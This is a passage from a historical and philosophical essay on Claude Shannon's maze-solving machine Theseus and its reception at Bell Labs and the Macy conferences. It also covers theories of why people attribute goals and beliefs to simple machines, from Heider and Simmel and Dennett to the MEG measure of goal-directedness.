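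So they thought the machine was more like a theory about rats than like actual rats. They were probably thinking of psychologists such as Hull. A machine that runs a maze on stored responses shows that such a mechanism would work, but not that rats have one.

The editors were less dismissive than *The Man-Machines* suggests. The paper treats their note as a sceptical verdict that demoted Theseus, perhaps unconsciously, from mouse to rat, but the machine Shannon had shown the meeting used a finger, not a mouse. The editors granted that anyone who wants to understand organisms should study organisms and not computers, and that "differences in levels of organization may be more than quantitative". They still thought comparisons with machines were useful where they held and "no less helpful whenever they break down". They argued that without such comparisons, nobody would have considered the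 experiments needed to find out how a nervous system or a social group differs from a machine.

Shannon's machine suggests an experiment with rats. In a changed maze, the machine's old directions could make it slower than if every relay had been reset to north. An experimenter could train one group of rats in a maze, alter the maze, and then compare them with rats that had never seen either version. If the trained rats did better, the comparison between rats and the machine would fail, because the rats would have kept something useful that the machine did not.

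This defence fits Gerard's complaint of the year before, when he asked the group to label its guesses as guesses. The editors used the machine in his "as if" spirit. It could be unlike a rat as long as it was clear enough for people to find out where the two differed.

### Telephones and logic at Bell Laboratories

Officially, the machine was telephone research. Bell Laboratories gave its researchers a good deal of freedom, but it paid for work on telephones and communication. According to Sugimoto, Shannon and his colleague John Pierce both acknowledged that the game-playing and maze-solving machines people built there officially had some other purpose.

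For the maze-solver, that purpose was mainly memory. The Bell System had more than 45 million telephones by 1955, over five times as many as in 1920, and it needed exchanges that could store numbers and make connections faster. Shannon stressed the memory circuit in his typescript on the finger machine. In June 1952 the staff magazine, *195 Bulletin*, covered the mouse version on a page headed "Mighty (Memory) Mouse". According to the page, the mouse's "brain" used the same relays as dial telephones, and the machine was meant to provide basic knowledge for improving the service.

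*Problem-solving electric mouse aids in improved telephone equipment research* (1952), printed a month later in *Electrical Engineering*, gives the same reason in almost the same words. Both texts probably came from one Bell Laboratories announcement, so they shouldn't count as two independent opinions. George Boehm, the science editor of *Newsweek*, made a similar point in the magazine *Computers and Automation* in 1953. He described a telephone exchange as, in a sense, an elaborate game machine, and Shannon's machines as a testing ground for new telephone ideas.

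At Bell Laboratories, Hendrik Bode argued in his March 1951 charter for the committee on digital computers that computers should be seen as the beginnings, in some sense, of thinking machines as well as arithmetical devices. He wrote that switching circuits obey well-defined logical rules and only happen to have important uses in arithmetic. He gave Shannon's maze-solver as a good example, though he added that this had not been obvious in advance. A few rules about how the moving part leaves each square determined everything the machine did.

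Five days after Bode signed the charter, J. Meszar, the director of switching, wrote a memorandum called "Switching—Its Rise from Practical Utility to Philosophical Heights". He compared switching to Cinderella, because the arrival of automatic computers had suddenly given it a place in society. He described a switching system as one that receives information, analyses and remembers it, makes logical decisions and acts on them.

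So when Shannon said "remembers" and "decides" at the Macy meeting that month, he was using ordinary words among Bell engineers, which is the best evidence that he meant them as technical shorthand. The engineers may still have meant them literally. Meszar insisted that his description was broad but not too fanciful, so he seems to have believed that exchanges really did remember and decide, in the only sense an engineer needed.

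By 1975 the official account had changed. *Mission Communications*, Prescott Mabon's history of the laboratories, still described the mouse as a demonstration of what telephone relays could do, but no longer gave better telephone exchanges as the mouse's purpose. Mabon credited the mouse with prompting researchers to use the logical power of computers for more than numerical calculation.

Shannon connected the machine with computers almost from the start. In the Bell film of 1952, as quoted in *The Man-Machines*, he told the public that "a small computing machine serves Theseus for a brain". The laboratories did not yet give this connection as the reason for building the machine, but Sugimoto goes too far in concluding that people made it only in retrospect and that Shannon himself never called the machine a computer.

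### The antitrust suit

In 1949 the United States Department of Justice brought an antitrust suit against AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, and its manufacturing company, Western Electric. The settlement of 1956 barred the group, including Bell Laboratories, from business unrelated to telephones and telegraphs. The group could build computers for its own use but could not sell them to others. Sugimoto therefore thinks it natural that, in the 1950s and 1960s, nobody at the laboratories officially presented the maze-solver as a step towards computers.

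Shannon built both versions and made the film while the suit was pending, so the terms of the settlement can't explain how Bell described them in 1952, though the suit itself might. Soni and Goodman see the film's shots of dials and switches as necessary public relations. They write that the company's managers were worried about regulators and had to avoid looking as if they were spending telephone profits on a toy mouse.

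Neither account quotes a manager who gave this reason, but it is plausible. If the company mainly wanted to hide its interest in computers, it did so poorly, since the film mentions a computing machine and Boehm's 1953 article also described the laboratories' Model VI, a general-purpose computer with about 4,600 relays. The suit better explains why Bell kept bringing up telephones than why it said little about computing.

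The law had not changed by 1975 either, and the settlement was still in force when Mabon's book came out. Sugimoto attributes the new account partly to Shannon's papers on artificial intelligence and partly to the laboratories' later work. In the 1960s they had developed an electronic telephone exchange that was much like a special-purpose computer, and had helped to write Multics, an operating system that let many people share one machine. By 1975, a connection that had seemed incidental in 1952 looked like the beginning of this work.

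It is harder to say whether the machine ever helped the telephone system. MIT Technology Review credits it with improvements to the network's memory and routing, but names no exchange or circuit that changed because of it. In 1952, Time compared each call to a mouse that must find the telephone at the other end "in the shortest possible time". The comparison fails because the machine kept its first successful route, however long, and an exchange that connected calls that way would have tied up a lot of wire. Sugimoto also wrongly describes the machine as finding the shortest path.

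### The mouse in magazines and on film

The public quickly came to associate the machine with the mouse rather than the finger. When Shannon published his survey of computers in October 1953, the note about the author mentioned "wide notice" only for his mechanical mouse.

*Popular Science* introduced the machine in March 1952 under the headline "This Mouse Is Smarter Than You Are". That claim is hard to support. Most readers could look down on a maze of 25 squares and trace a way through it in a few seconds. The mouse could not see, so it took a minute or two to find a way through by bumping into walls, and its second run was impressive only because it was blind.

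The magazine's photographs were more informative than its headline. According to *“Theseus” Maze-Solving Mouse*, the photographers used a modified mouse carrying a lamp, so a long exposure recorded its path as a line of light. *Life* printed a similar pair of photographs in July, with the exploratory run above the direct one. These pictures show the change between runs about as fairly as a psychologist's error count would. They don't show the electromagnet under the floor, so a reader of the photographs alone would naturally have credited the mouse with the improvement.

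Time's May 1952 story first described Theseus as a clever animal and then explained how the machine worked. On the first trip Theseus "does not behave very intelligently" and blunders about, but on the second he "shows his talent". Two paragraphs later the magazine admits that he "isn't much of a mouse" and attributes his smart behaviour to the relays and the moving magnet. Most of this is accurate, but Time was wrong that the relays kept all of his successful moves.

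The engineers' journal was less careful than *Time* in some ways. *Problem-solving electric mouse aids in improved telephone equipment research* credits the mouse with a "man-made super-memory", but its 50 memory relays could have stored only one fifteen-digit number. The article also says the mouse instantly forgets each maze, although the old directions stayed in the relays until new ones replaced them.

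In another passage the mouse sets off "after a brief pause to get its bearings". The same article later explains that when someone put the mouse on the floor, it tripped a switch, and the electromagnet had to travel to that spot before the mouse could move. The first passage describes this mechanical delay as if the mouse were thinking. Readers who reached the explanation could correct that impression, but the article never points out that the two passages describe the same few seconds.

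Bell's seven-minute film was more cautious about the machine's mind. Shannon told viewers that solving a problem and remembering the solution takes a certain level of mental activity, "something akin, perhaps, to a brain". He pointed out the "brain cells of Theseus, if you like", behind a small mirror. "Perhaps" and "if you like" are the kind of qualifiers Gerard had wanted. He was less guarded when he shut the mouse in a single square and said that "like the rest of us" it occasionally found itself in such a situation.

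The film's editing made the machine look better than its narration did. According to MIT Technology Review, the film cuts away to the telephone network while the mouse is exploring. When it returns about a minute later, Shannon is holding the mouse and announces that it has finished learning. He puts the mouse down, and it reaches the brass cheese in 18 seconds. The audience sees this whole faultless run but only part of the bumping and turning that made it possible.

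Henry Pollak, who later directed mathematics at Bell Laboratories, recalled in *The Man-Machines* that after a demonstration of the machine to AT&T's directors, one of them proposed making Shannon a member of the board. His colleagues struggled to dissuade him, and finally did so by pointing out that Shannon did not own enough shares.

### Hayles on describing people as machines

The magazines described a machine as though it were an animal. Hayles is more concerned with how such comparisons change the understanding of humans. She argues that if a machine can have a neurosis, then a human neurosis becomes the kind of thing a mechanism can have. She rejects the editors' view that such comparisons are neutral aids to research, because each one carries assumptions from one side to the other, whether or not anyone notices. Denying the likeness doesn't avoid the problem, because someone who says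 a chicken is not like a tractor has still described the chicken in terms of tractors.

Her best evidence comes from the sixth Macy conference, in 1949, and does not concern Shannon's machine. John Stroud of the US Naval Electronic Laboratory described a gunner who passes information from a radar set to an anti-aircraft gun. The machines on both sides of the man were well understood, and Stroud asked what kind of machine people had put between them. Frank Fremont-Smith objected that a man in an experiment is never only between two machines, because the scientist who studies him also affects him. Stroud later called the human observer a marvellous but noisy and erratic set of portable instruments, to be used "until something better comes along".

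Some members of the group talked about people as machines, but Stroud was doing so two years before Shannon's demonstration, and McCulloch had been doing so for longer. The finger machine could at most have strengthened the habit. In most of the comparisons in the published discussion of 1951, speakers applied words for people to the machine, as when McCulloch likened it to a man who knows his way about a town.

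The argument about the chicken and the tractor is also difficult to test, since similarities and differences both count in its favour. A more modest version seems right, which is that anyone who compares a rat with Shannon's machine will be more likely to ask what the rat stores and how it forgets than whether it is frightened. The editors valued the comparison for the experiments it suggested, but Hayles gives a reason to notice which ones it leaves out.

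However, some of the assumptions she finds in the machine don't fit it. She reads it as a goal-seeker that learns through corrective feedback and tends towards a stable state, which is a fair description of the homeostat. But the finger in Shannon's machine got no signal about its distance from the goal, and Shannon could reverse the machine's feedback loops without doing any harm.

She also treats the finger's loop as a case of reflexivity, by which she means turning a system's rules back on itself to produce more complex behaviour. But circling the same four squares is not complex behaviour. The move counter, which ended the loop, comes closer to her definition because it changes the machine's rules in response to the machine's own record of moves.

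Hayles writes that the Macy group "quickly dubbed it a rat". The printed volume supports only the narrower claim that its three editors, who had all taken part in the discussion, called the machine a rat in their introduction. Nobody uses the word for the machine in the discussion itself, though members may have used it informally.

### Lemov on control and breakdown

Rebecca Lemov, a historian of science at Harvard, connects the machine with interrogation in *Running Amok in Labyrinthine Systems*, published in Limn. She compares the 1951 demonstration with American research on "coercive persuasion", which she dates to the same year. The apparent power of communist brainwashing had alarmed the public, and behavioural scientists set out to explain it. They came to treat the prisoner and the prison as one system. An interrogator could change a prisoner by controlling temperature, noise, sleep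 and incoming messages, much as Shannon changed the machine's behaviour by moving its partitions. Lemov traces these methods through studies of sensory deprivation to the "soft torture" of prisoners after 2001.

Lemov claims only that Shannon's machine and the interrogators' methods both grew out of thinking about systems, not that the interrogators got the idea from Shannon. The comparison has some force, because in both cases somebody outside controls the surroundings, but the historical claim is weaker. By her own account, the scientists concluded that brainwashing was little more than what psychologists had been doing to rats in mazes for decades. If they were right, the methods could have developed without cybernetics.

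Her version of the demonstration is also more dramatic than the record. She writes that the machine, "fondly christened 'Rat'", shocked the audience by solving the maze and then unnerved them by getting stuck in a loop "from which it could never emerge without external input". But the transcript shows that the move counter freed the finger after about six rounds, and nobody had to touch it.

This matters to her argument because she presents the success and the breakdown as two possible futures, one of control and one of chaos, but Shannon showed a machine that failed and then recovered. A system with a built-in remedy for its own failures might be just as sinister a model for a prison, but it would illustrate a different fear.

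Lemov also misplaces the jokes, attaching "all too human" to the machine's success in the maze and Brosin's remark about Orwell to the loop. In the transcript, both follow von Foerster's question about a maze without a goal. The "five-foot square" maze is probably a slip for five squares by five, since the mouse version's maze stood on a base of only 26 inches. The printed discussion consists largely of people asking about relays and strategies. They may also have been shocked or spellbound, but that can't be determined from the transcript.

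### An early example of machine learning

Recent writers usually place the machine in the history of artificial intelligence. In 2019, MIT Technology Review called it "one of the world's first examples of machine learning", which is reasonable if "first" allows for the mechanical rat and other machines of the 1930s. The same article says that relays had never learned before Shannon's machine. This is harder to defend, because the homeostat, built partly from relays and telephone switches, was working in 1948, and Pitts, for one, thought that it learned.

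Theseus inspired some later work, but Mazin Gilbert, an AT&T vice president, probably credited it with too much when he told the magazine that it "inspired the whole field of AI". Much of early artificial intelligence was about games, logic and language. Berkeley planned a robot on the same lines as Theseus, and Minsky and Edmonds gave SNARC a copy of the maze. Sugimoto mentions a more direct descendant, the micromouse contests that began in the 1970s, in which small robots race through mazes. The organisers of a 1979 contest put on a commemorative demonstration of Shannon's machine.

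In another article, MIT Technology Review calls Theseus a proof of concept for the idea that circuit design comes down to yes-or-no questions. Shannon had proved that on paper in his master's thesis, more than ten years before he built the machine. The article also connects Theseus with SNARC and with the wooden computer mouse that Douglas Engelbart devised in 1964. The connection to Engelbart's mouse is based only on the shared name, wood and wheels.

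Researchers now often compare learning systems by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. The figures in *AI Models*, Epoch AI's database of such systems, come from publications where possible. Otherwise, Epoch AI's researchers estimate them from the model's design and training data, or from the hardware and how long it ran. They label a figure "Confident" if they think it is accurate to within a factor of three, "Likely" if within a factor of ten and "Speculative" if within a factor of thirty.

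It is unclear how to apply this measure to Shannon's machine. If only additions and multiplications count, the machine used none to learn a maze. If relay settings count, the total is 200 to 400, because a typical search entered 100 to 200 squares and the machine set two relays each time the finger left a square. Counting the readings of those relays as well doubles the total. If all 75 or so relays count at every step, the total is up to 15,000. A speculative figure of 1,000 would represent anything from about 33 to 30,000, a range that includes all these counts except zero.

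A higher total for training compute in Shannon's machine would mostly mean that the finger had taken longer to find the goal, whereas in a modern system more training compute usually brings better performance.

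## Why people see goals and learning in simple machines

People attribute wishes and intentions even to a few cardboard shapes, which are much less lifelike than the toy mouse in the magazines.

### Triangles that fight

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Heider and Simmel, at Smith College in Massachusetts, made a film about two and a half minutes long. It showed a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They animated the cut-out shapes by shifting them slightly between exposures, then showed the film twice to each of three groups of women students.

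The 34 students in the first group only had to write down what happened. One used almost entirely geometric terms, but she too was calling the large triangle "he" by the end. The other 33 described the shapes as living things, mostly people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she turns up with another man, and the two men fight.

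Heider and Simmel told the 36 students in the second group to treat the shapes as people, so their answers show how closely people agree when they do this, but not how often they do it unprompted. Thirty-five students called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and 33 said that the disc went into the house for protection or to get away from the fight. Another 44 students had the same instruction but watched the film backwards. All but two of them saw the shapes as people, but they didn't agree on the plot. One described a prisoner escaping from his executioner, and another a couple arguing over a child.

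Heider and Simmel thought that how viewers interpreted a movement depended largely on which shape seemed to start it. The flap never moved unless a shape was touching it, so everybody saw the shapes pushing the flap rather than the reverse. When the large triangle ran up to the small one and stopped, and the small one then moved off, students saw the large one hit the small one. When the film was shown backward, they saw the small triangle hit the large one. If two shapes moved in line without touching, students saw either the one behind chasing or the one in front leading, depending on the characters they had already given the shapes.

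By this account, the mouse version was likely to mislead viewers, because the mouse moved while the partitions stood still, and the electromagnet that pulled it was hidden under the floor. The finger travelled along a screw on a motor-driven carriage, so more of the cause was visible. People would probably say more about the mouse's intentions than about the finger's, although nobody seems to have compared reactions to the two.

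*Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* points out that much of the later research reused the same black-and-white film. That research therefore can't show how much the results depend on the film's plot. The plot involves a bully, a couple and a locked house, which gives viewers more of a story than a finger moving through a maze does.

### What infants expect

In 1995 György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and two colleagues reported an experiment that involved no story and tested one-year-olds, who, unlike adults, have not heard many stories about bullies. The infants watched a small circle on a screen repeatedly jump over a barrier and join a large circle, until they lost interest. The researchers then removed the barrier. Sometimes the small circle now went straight across, and sometimes it made the same jump as before, with nothing in its way. The infants looked longer at the jump, although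 they had already seen it many times. Psychologists take longer looking as a sign that something was unexpected.

A comparison group had watched the same jump with the barrier out of the way, so the jump had served no purpose. These infants did not look longer at the jump afterwards. Both groups had watched the same motion, so the difference must have come from where the barrier stood. This suggests that the infants expected the circle to take a sensible way to its goal. It also counts against some theorists' proposal, which Csibra (2003) describes in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, that infants rely on cues in the motion itself.

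*Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), which extends the finding to nine-month-olds, distinguishes two explanations of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only an outcome, while "It wanted to be on the other side" mentions a state of mind. The paper argues that infants begin with the first kind of explanation and that children later build the second kind on it. If this is right, a person can see a goal in a movement without attributing a mind to whatever is moving. Somebody who said that Shannon's finger turned east to get to the goal might have been explaining the turn only by its outcome, as infants may do with a moving circle.

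Shannon's machine would have failed the infants' test. Once it had learned a route around a partition, the operator could remove the partition and the finger would still take the detour, like the circle that jumped when there was no obstacle in its way.

### What people say and what they believe

Heider and Simmel explained in their method section that they described their film in terms of fights and chases because a purely geometrical description would be too complicated to follow. They clearly did not believe that the cardboard shapes were really fighting. Some of their students also described the shapes as if they were people. One wrote about "our hero and his sweet" and apologised for not having caught the exact conversation.

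Written descriptions therefore show which words come easily to people, but finding out what people believe takes other evidence. In 2019 Serena Marchesi and her colleagues showed people picture sequences of a humanoid robot called iCub and asked them to mark on a scale whether a mechanical or a mental explanation fitted each one better. The average answer was somewhat towards the mechanical end. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans directly whether the chatbot ChatGPT had conscious experiences, in a survey published in 2024, and about two thirds allowed at least some possibility that it did. But marking a scale takes little effort, and people who have never thought about the question still have to give an answer.

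People are less likely to speak loosely when they have to make a prediction. If someone says that the finger wants to reach the goal, an operator can open a short cut and ask where the finger will go next. Someone who means it should predict that the finger will take the short cut, while someone who was only speaking loosely will ask how the circuit works, as most of the speakers at the Macy meeting did.

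### Dennett's intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett went further and made successful prediction the whole test of whether a thing has beliefs. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, one works from its materials and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what its maker designed it to do, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and then which desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicts that it will act on them.

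The intentional stance works very well on people and quite well on chess computers. Dennett claimed that it also works on clams and, a little, on lightning. An electrician had told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths, which was useful to know when protecting a water pump. Dennett concluded that anything whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the full sense of the word.

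Dennett saw that this view might attribute beliefs and desires to everything. One could say that the lectern in his lecture room believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. One would then predict, correctly, that it will stay put. Dennett excluded the lectern because the beliefs and desires add nothing to the prediction, since everybody already knew that it would not move and he had chosen its desires to match.

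Robert Nozick, another American philosopher, raised a more serious difficulty. Suppose Martians arrived who were such good physicists that they could calculate every human movement from the particles up. To them, people would be what thermostats are to engineers. If having beliefs means only that someone finds it useful to ascribe them, people would have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view.

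Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing something real. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's finger moves as he telephones an order for 500 General Motors shares. But the stockbroker, or countless other people, could have placed the order with countless other movements, and the effect on the market would have been the same. All these movements have in common that somebody wanted to buy the shares, and the Martians could predict every movement correctly without seeing this.

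An engineer who knows the finger machine's rules is in the same position as Dennett's Martians. In the six-square maze, the finger reaches the pin from all 5,120 combinations of starting square and remembered directions, by a variety of routes. If the engineer traced the runs relay by relay and never noticed that they all end at the pin, Dennett could fairly say that the engineer had missed a pattern. Knowing the goal also makes some predictions much easier. Anyone who knows it can predict that the finger will be there after ten minutes in a maze it has never tried, while working this out from the rules might take hundreds of steps.

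### Predicting Shannon's machine

The pattern holds for where the finger ends up. It is much less reliable for how the finger gets there, as a few tests show. One of them uses the six-square maze after the machine has learned the way from square 4 to the pin in square 6. The operator then opens the bottom row:

```
Learned maze        With a short cut

1 --- 2 --- 3       1 --- 2 --- 3
|     |     |       |     |     |
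4     5     6       4 --- 5 --- 6
```

| Test | Prediction from "it wants the goal" | Prediction from the rules, which is what happens |
|---|---|---|
| Start from another square the finger has visited | It goes to the goal | It follows the remembered directions to the goal |
| Put a partition in its way | It tries another way round | It backs off, turns counterclockwise and tries the next side |
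| Send it round a loop | It leaves after one round at most | It keeps circling until it has made 24 moves |
| Open a short cut | It takes the new route of two moves | It takes the old route of four moves on every run |
| Let a run fail while most of the old directions are still right | It uses the good directions first | It tries every old direction last |

The two descriptions agree about the first two tests and differ on the rest. But the three failures don't count equally against the claim that the machine has a goal. Dennett's rule is to credit a system with believing only the relevant truths that its experience has made available, and the machine's experience has not revealed the short cut. Its finger cannot see, and it has not touched the east side of square 4 since hitting a wall there on the first run. A blindfolded person who had learned the same route might well keep to it.

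In the loop, however, the finger returns to the same four squares six times, and the circuit reads the same relays each time. A rational agent would know from that experience that it was going in circles. The last test fits the behavior of a rational agent even less. In the six-square maze with the goal in square 5, correct directions left in the relays lengthen a new search from three moves to eleven, because the machine tries those directions last, which no sensible agent that wanted the goal would do.

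One can always repair the description by saying that the machine wants the goal but is stubborn for exactly 24 moves, after which it loses faith in everything it has learned. This predicts every case correctly, but only because whoever wrote it had first looked up the counter and the turning rule. Like the lectern's wishes, the machine's have been made to fit its behavior. In Dennett's scheme, the design stance suits the finger machine better. A person who knows what Shannon designed it to do can predict all five results without asking what it believes.

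### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that people could ascribe beliefs even to machines that did not puzzle them. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) distinguished between whether ascribing a belief is legitimate and whether it is useful. It is legitimate if it expresses the same information about a machine as about a person, and useful if it helps people to understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate but hardly useful, and McCarthy admitted that he chose the example partly to provoke.

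McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree too warm, turns it on when the room is a degree too cold, and otherwise leaves it alone. He attributed to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too hot, too cold or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He did not attribute to it any beliefs about whether the heat is on or about unrelated facts, such as who won the battle of Waterloo.

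Ascribing beliefs to machines becomes useful with slightly larger systems. When the upper floor of McCarthy's house got too hot, he wondered whether the thermostat there mistakenly believed that it was cold, or whether the furnace's thermostat was mistaken about the water. In fact, a controller had tried to shut off the hot water but couldn't because a valve had stuck. McCarthy could tell from each description which part to check. He made the same case for large computer programs, where a complete simulation might be a billion times too slow and a fault might be easiest to describe as a false belief.

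This method of ascribing beliefs is awkward to apply to Shannon's machine. Suppose the relays for a square store "east". While the machine follows the goal strategy, the obvious belief to ascribe is that the goal lies to the east. After the counter runs out, the relays still store "east", but the finger tries east last. Either the belief has reversed without any change in the memory, or it was the wrong belief to ascribe. McCarthy preferred to ascribe few beliefs, and ones that change as little as possible. By that standard, the best candidate is the belief that the finger last left this square to the east, which fits both strategies. The relays store exactly that direction, so calling it a "belief" here adds nothing to calling it a "remembered direction".

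John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, thought it absurd to say that simple machines have beliefs. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints a passage in which he admires McCarthy's courage for holding that almost any problem-solving machine can be said to have them. Searle recalls asking McCarthy what his own thermostat believed, and McCarthy answered with the three beliefs. In 1980 Searle argued that a theory of the mind has to start from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that gives beliefs to both is no longer about the mind. McCarthy replied a few years later that excluding simple cases like the thermostat was like starting the number system at two. People can recognize no objects or a single object without the numbers zero and one, but arithmetic works better with both.

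This reply works only if a thermostat's beliefs and a person's lie on one scale, as the numbers one and a million do, which Searle denied. Dennett sided with McCarthy but asked what lies between the thermostat and the person. A simple thermostat's control would work just as well for the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so hardly anything ties its states to temperature. If it could also see people shivering, knew some geography and had to buy its own fuel, it would suit fewer and fewer other jobs, and its states would come to be about heat in particular. The finger machine is still close to the simple thermostat, because its 50 memory relays could as easily route a call through a grid of 25 telephone exchanges as guide a finger through a maze.

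### Braitenberg's vehicles

In his short book *Vehicles* (1984), Valentino Braitenberg, a brain researcher in Tübingen, describes a series of imaginary toy carts. One of the earliest has two light sensors in front and two motors behind. Each sensor drives the motor on its own side, and stronger light makes the motor run faster. If a lamp stands to the left, the left sensor might read 3 and the right sensor 2, so the left wheel turns faster and the cart swings right, away from the lamp. If the builder crosses the wires, the right wheel turns faster instead. The cart then swings left, toward the lamp, and speeds up as it gets closer, until it hits the lamp.

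Braitenberg called the first cart a coward and the second aggressive. Another cart, whose connections slow the motors in bright light, comes to rest facing the lamp, and he called that love. He drew a general lesson, which he named the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. It is easy to invent a mechanism that does something interesting, and much harder to work out the mechanism by watching it. Observers who have to guess at the mechanism will usually guess one that is too complicated.

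People can overestimate the mechanism inside a simple machine even without Braitenberg's vocabulary. Later writers who knew how Shannon's mouse behaved credited its relays with storing a map of the walls, but the relays held less than that. This answers the objection that Braitenberg supplied the complicated guesses himself by calling two crossed wires aggression. His carts are still limited as evidence about animals, because the fact that a cart can charge at a lamp with two wires does not show that anything in an angry dog works that way.

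Unlike the finger, the aggressive cart receives a signal from its goal throughout its approach. Yet a person watching the finger run through a maze it has already learned would probably think it more purposeful than the cart, because it turns corners.

### McDermott and G0034

Builders can mislead themselves too. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) made fun of his colleagues for using what he called wishful mnemonics, names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL for parts of a program. A researcher who calls his main loop UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question", according to a passage that *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) takes from the researcher Melanie Mitchell. He should instead call it G0034 and see whether he can convince himself or anyone else that G0034 does any understanding.

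If we rename Shannon's "discouragement circuit" G0034, we are left with a device that counts to 24 and then changes the order in which the finger tries the sides of a square. Discouraged people slow down or give up, but the finger carries on at the same speed with a different rule. Nobody who saw G0034 in a wiring diagram would have thought of discouragement. The word "memory" fits the memory relays much better. Whatever we call them, they hold information about an earlier run, and a later run depends on it. Most people would agree that this is a kind of memory, even without the name to prompt them.

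McDermott's proposal is unworkable as advice on how to write programs, because no one could repair a large program whose parts all had names like G0034. McCarthy had also pointed out that it is often easier to debug a program in terms of the beliefs and goals its designer had in mind. But a part can have a readable name, such as "move counter", that implies nothing about the mind. McDermott's G0034 is most useful as a test that a builder applies once, before naming a part.

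### Measuring goal-directedness

Under all of these positions, someone still has to judge whether "it wants the goal" predicts the machine's behaviour well enough. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it is pursuing a given goal than by guessing at random.

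The calculation begins with a list of the system's decisions, the circumstances in which it makes them and the outcomes that might matter to it. The next ingredient is a utility function, which gives each outcome a value. A clumsy agent may still have a goal, so the method does not assume perfect play. For every level of success that is possible, it constructs an imaginary agent that achieves exactly that level on average and is otherwise as random as it can be. This is where the "maximum entropy" comes in, since entropy measures randomness. The method then picks whichever imaginary agent predicts the real system best:

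```
MEG = max over imaginary agents of the average of
      [ ln(probability the agent gave to the actual choice)
        − ln(1 / number of options) ]
```

If there are several decisions, one adds up the bracket for all of them before taking the average.

The paper's own example is a mouse that stands between two squares, one with cheese, and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. An imaginary agent goes towards the cheese with probability *e*<sup>β</sup> / (*e*<sup>β</sup> + *e*<sup>−β</sup>), where β measures how strongly the value affects its choice. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at infinite β it always goes towards the cheese. The agent that best predicts the mouse has β = ln 2, which gives a probability of 2 / (2 + ½), or 0.8.

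The natural logarithm of 0.8 is −0.22 and that of 0.2 is −1.61. The mouse's actual choices also split 0.8 to 0.2, so the average is 0.8 × −0.22 + 0.2 × −1.61, or −0.50. Random guessing scores ln ½, or −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. It would be 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, if the mouse always went to the cheese, and zero if it chose at random.

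MacDermott and colleagues proved that doubling all the values or adding a constant to them does not change the score, and that the score is zero for any outcome the system cannot affect.

One move by the finger of Shannon's machine is simple enough to score in the same way. In this example, the finger starts in square 2 of the original six-square maze. That square has openings to the west, south and east, and the pin is in one of the three neighbouring squares, chosen at random. The three openings are the options, and only touching the pin on the next move has value.

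| State of the machine | Where the finger goes | Reaches the pin | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring, all directions at north | West every time | 1 time in 3 | 0 |
| Has learned where the pin is | Towards the pin | Every time | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| Has learned, but the operator has since moved the pin to another neighbouring square | Towards the old position | Never | ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.41 |

The exploring machine's score of zero fits the observation that the pin's location does not guide the search. The finger will certainly find the pin eventually, but its first move gives no evidence of that. Over a whole run, the machine would probably score above zero, because it doesn't waste moves by turning straight back.

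The finger scores 0.41 even though it misses every time, because it misses more consistently than chance would. A person who knew where the pin was could rule out one of the three openings. The formula also counts systematic avoidance as a goal. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such cases a minus sign, which would make this score −0.41.

Scoring the complete machine would take more decisions. Somebody would have to choose a mixture of mazes, pins and starting squares, and the score would depend on that choice. The machine would do better on unchanged mazes than on mazes with loops like the one Shannon demonstrated. The description of each situation would have to include the contents of the relays, the side from which the finger entered the square and the state of the counter. The scoring would also need a time limit or a penalty for each move, because even a finger that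 turned at random would eventually reach the pin.

MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect in an experiment. Their simulated agent crossed a four-by-ten grid along the edge of a cliff, and wind sometimes blew it towards the drop. When they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, the score of the best possible agent went down, because more ways of behaving would have done well. In another experiment, they replaced a growing share of the agent's moves with random ones, and the score fell towards zero.

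The method also requires trying out other ways of behaving in the same surroundings, so records of what a system did aren't enough to score it. This isn't a problem for a maze of 25 squares, which is easy to simulate.

The most difficult choice is which outcomes to consider. The exploring finger scored zero for reaching the pin, but it went west every time, so it would have scored 1.10, the maximum, if the supposed goal had been to enter square 1. Richard Taylor complained in 1950 that any result of a lifeless process can be called its goal, and the formula does not remove this problem. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a system whose actions are fixed is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, and that a low score may mean only that nobody thought of the right goal.

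*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) uses physics to argue for a similar dependence on the observer. Goal-directed behaviour takes many starting states to one final state, as when a football from anywhere in the stadium ends up in the net. Information about the starting state is lost, and the entropy of what the observer is describing goes down. But the laws of physics are reversible, so the loss must come from the description. Someone who watches only the finger's position sees five starting squares lead to one, but someone who could also track the heat in every relay coil could, in principle, still find the differences between the five starts.

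### Language models

Researchers now ask these questions about language models, and they disagree about whether there is anything to measure. Dennett insisted that facts about belief are not in the eye of the beholder, but the title of *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) states the opposite view about goals.

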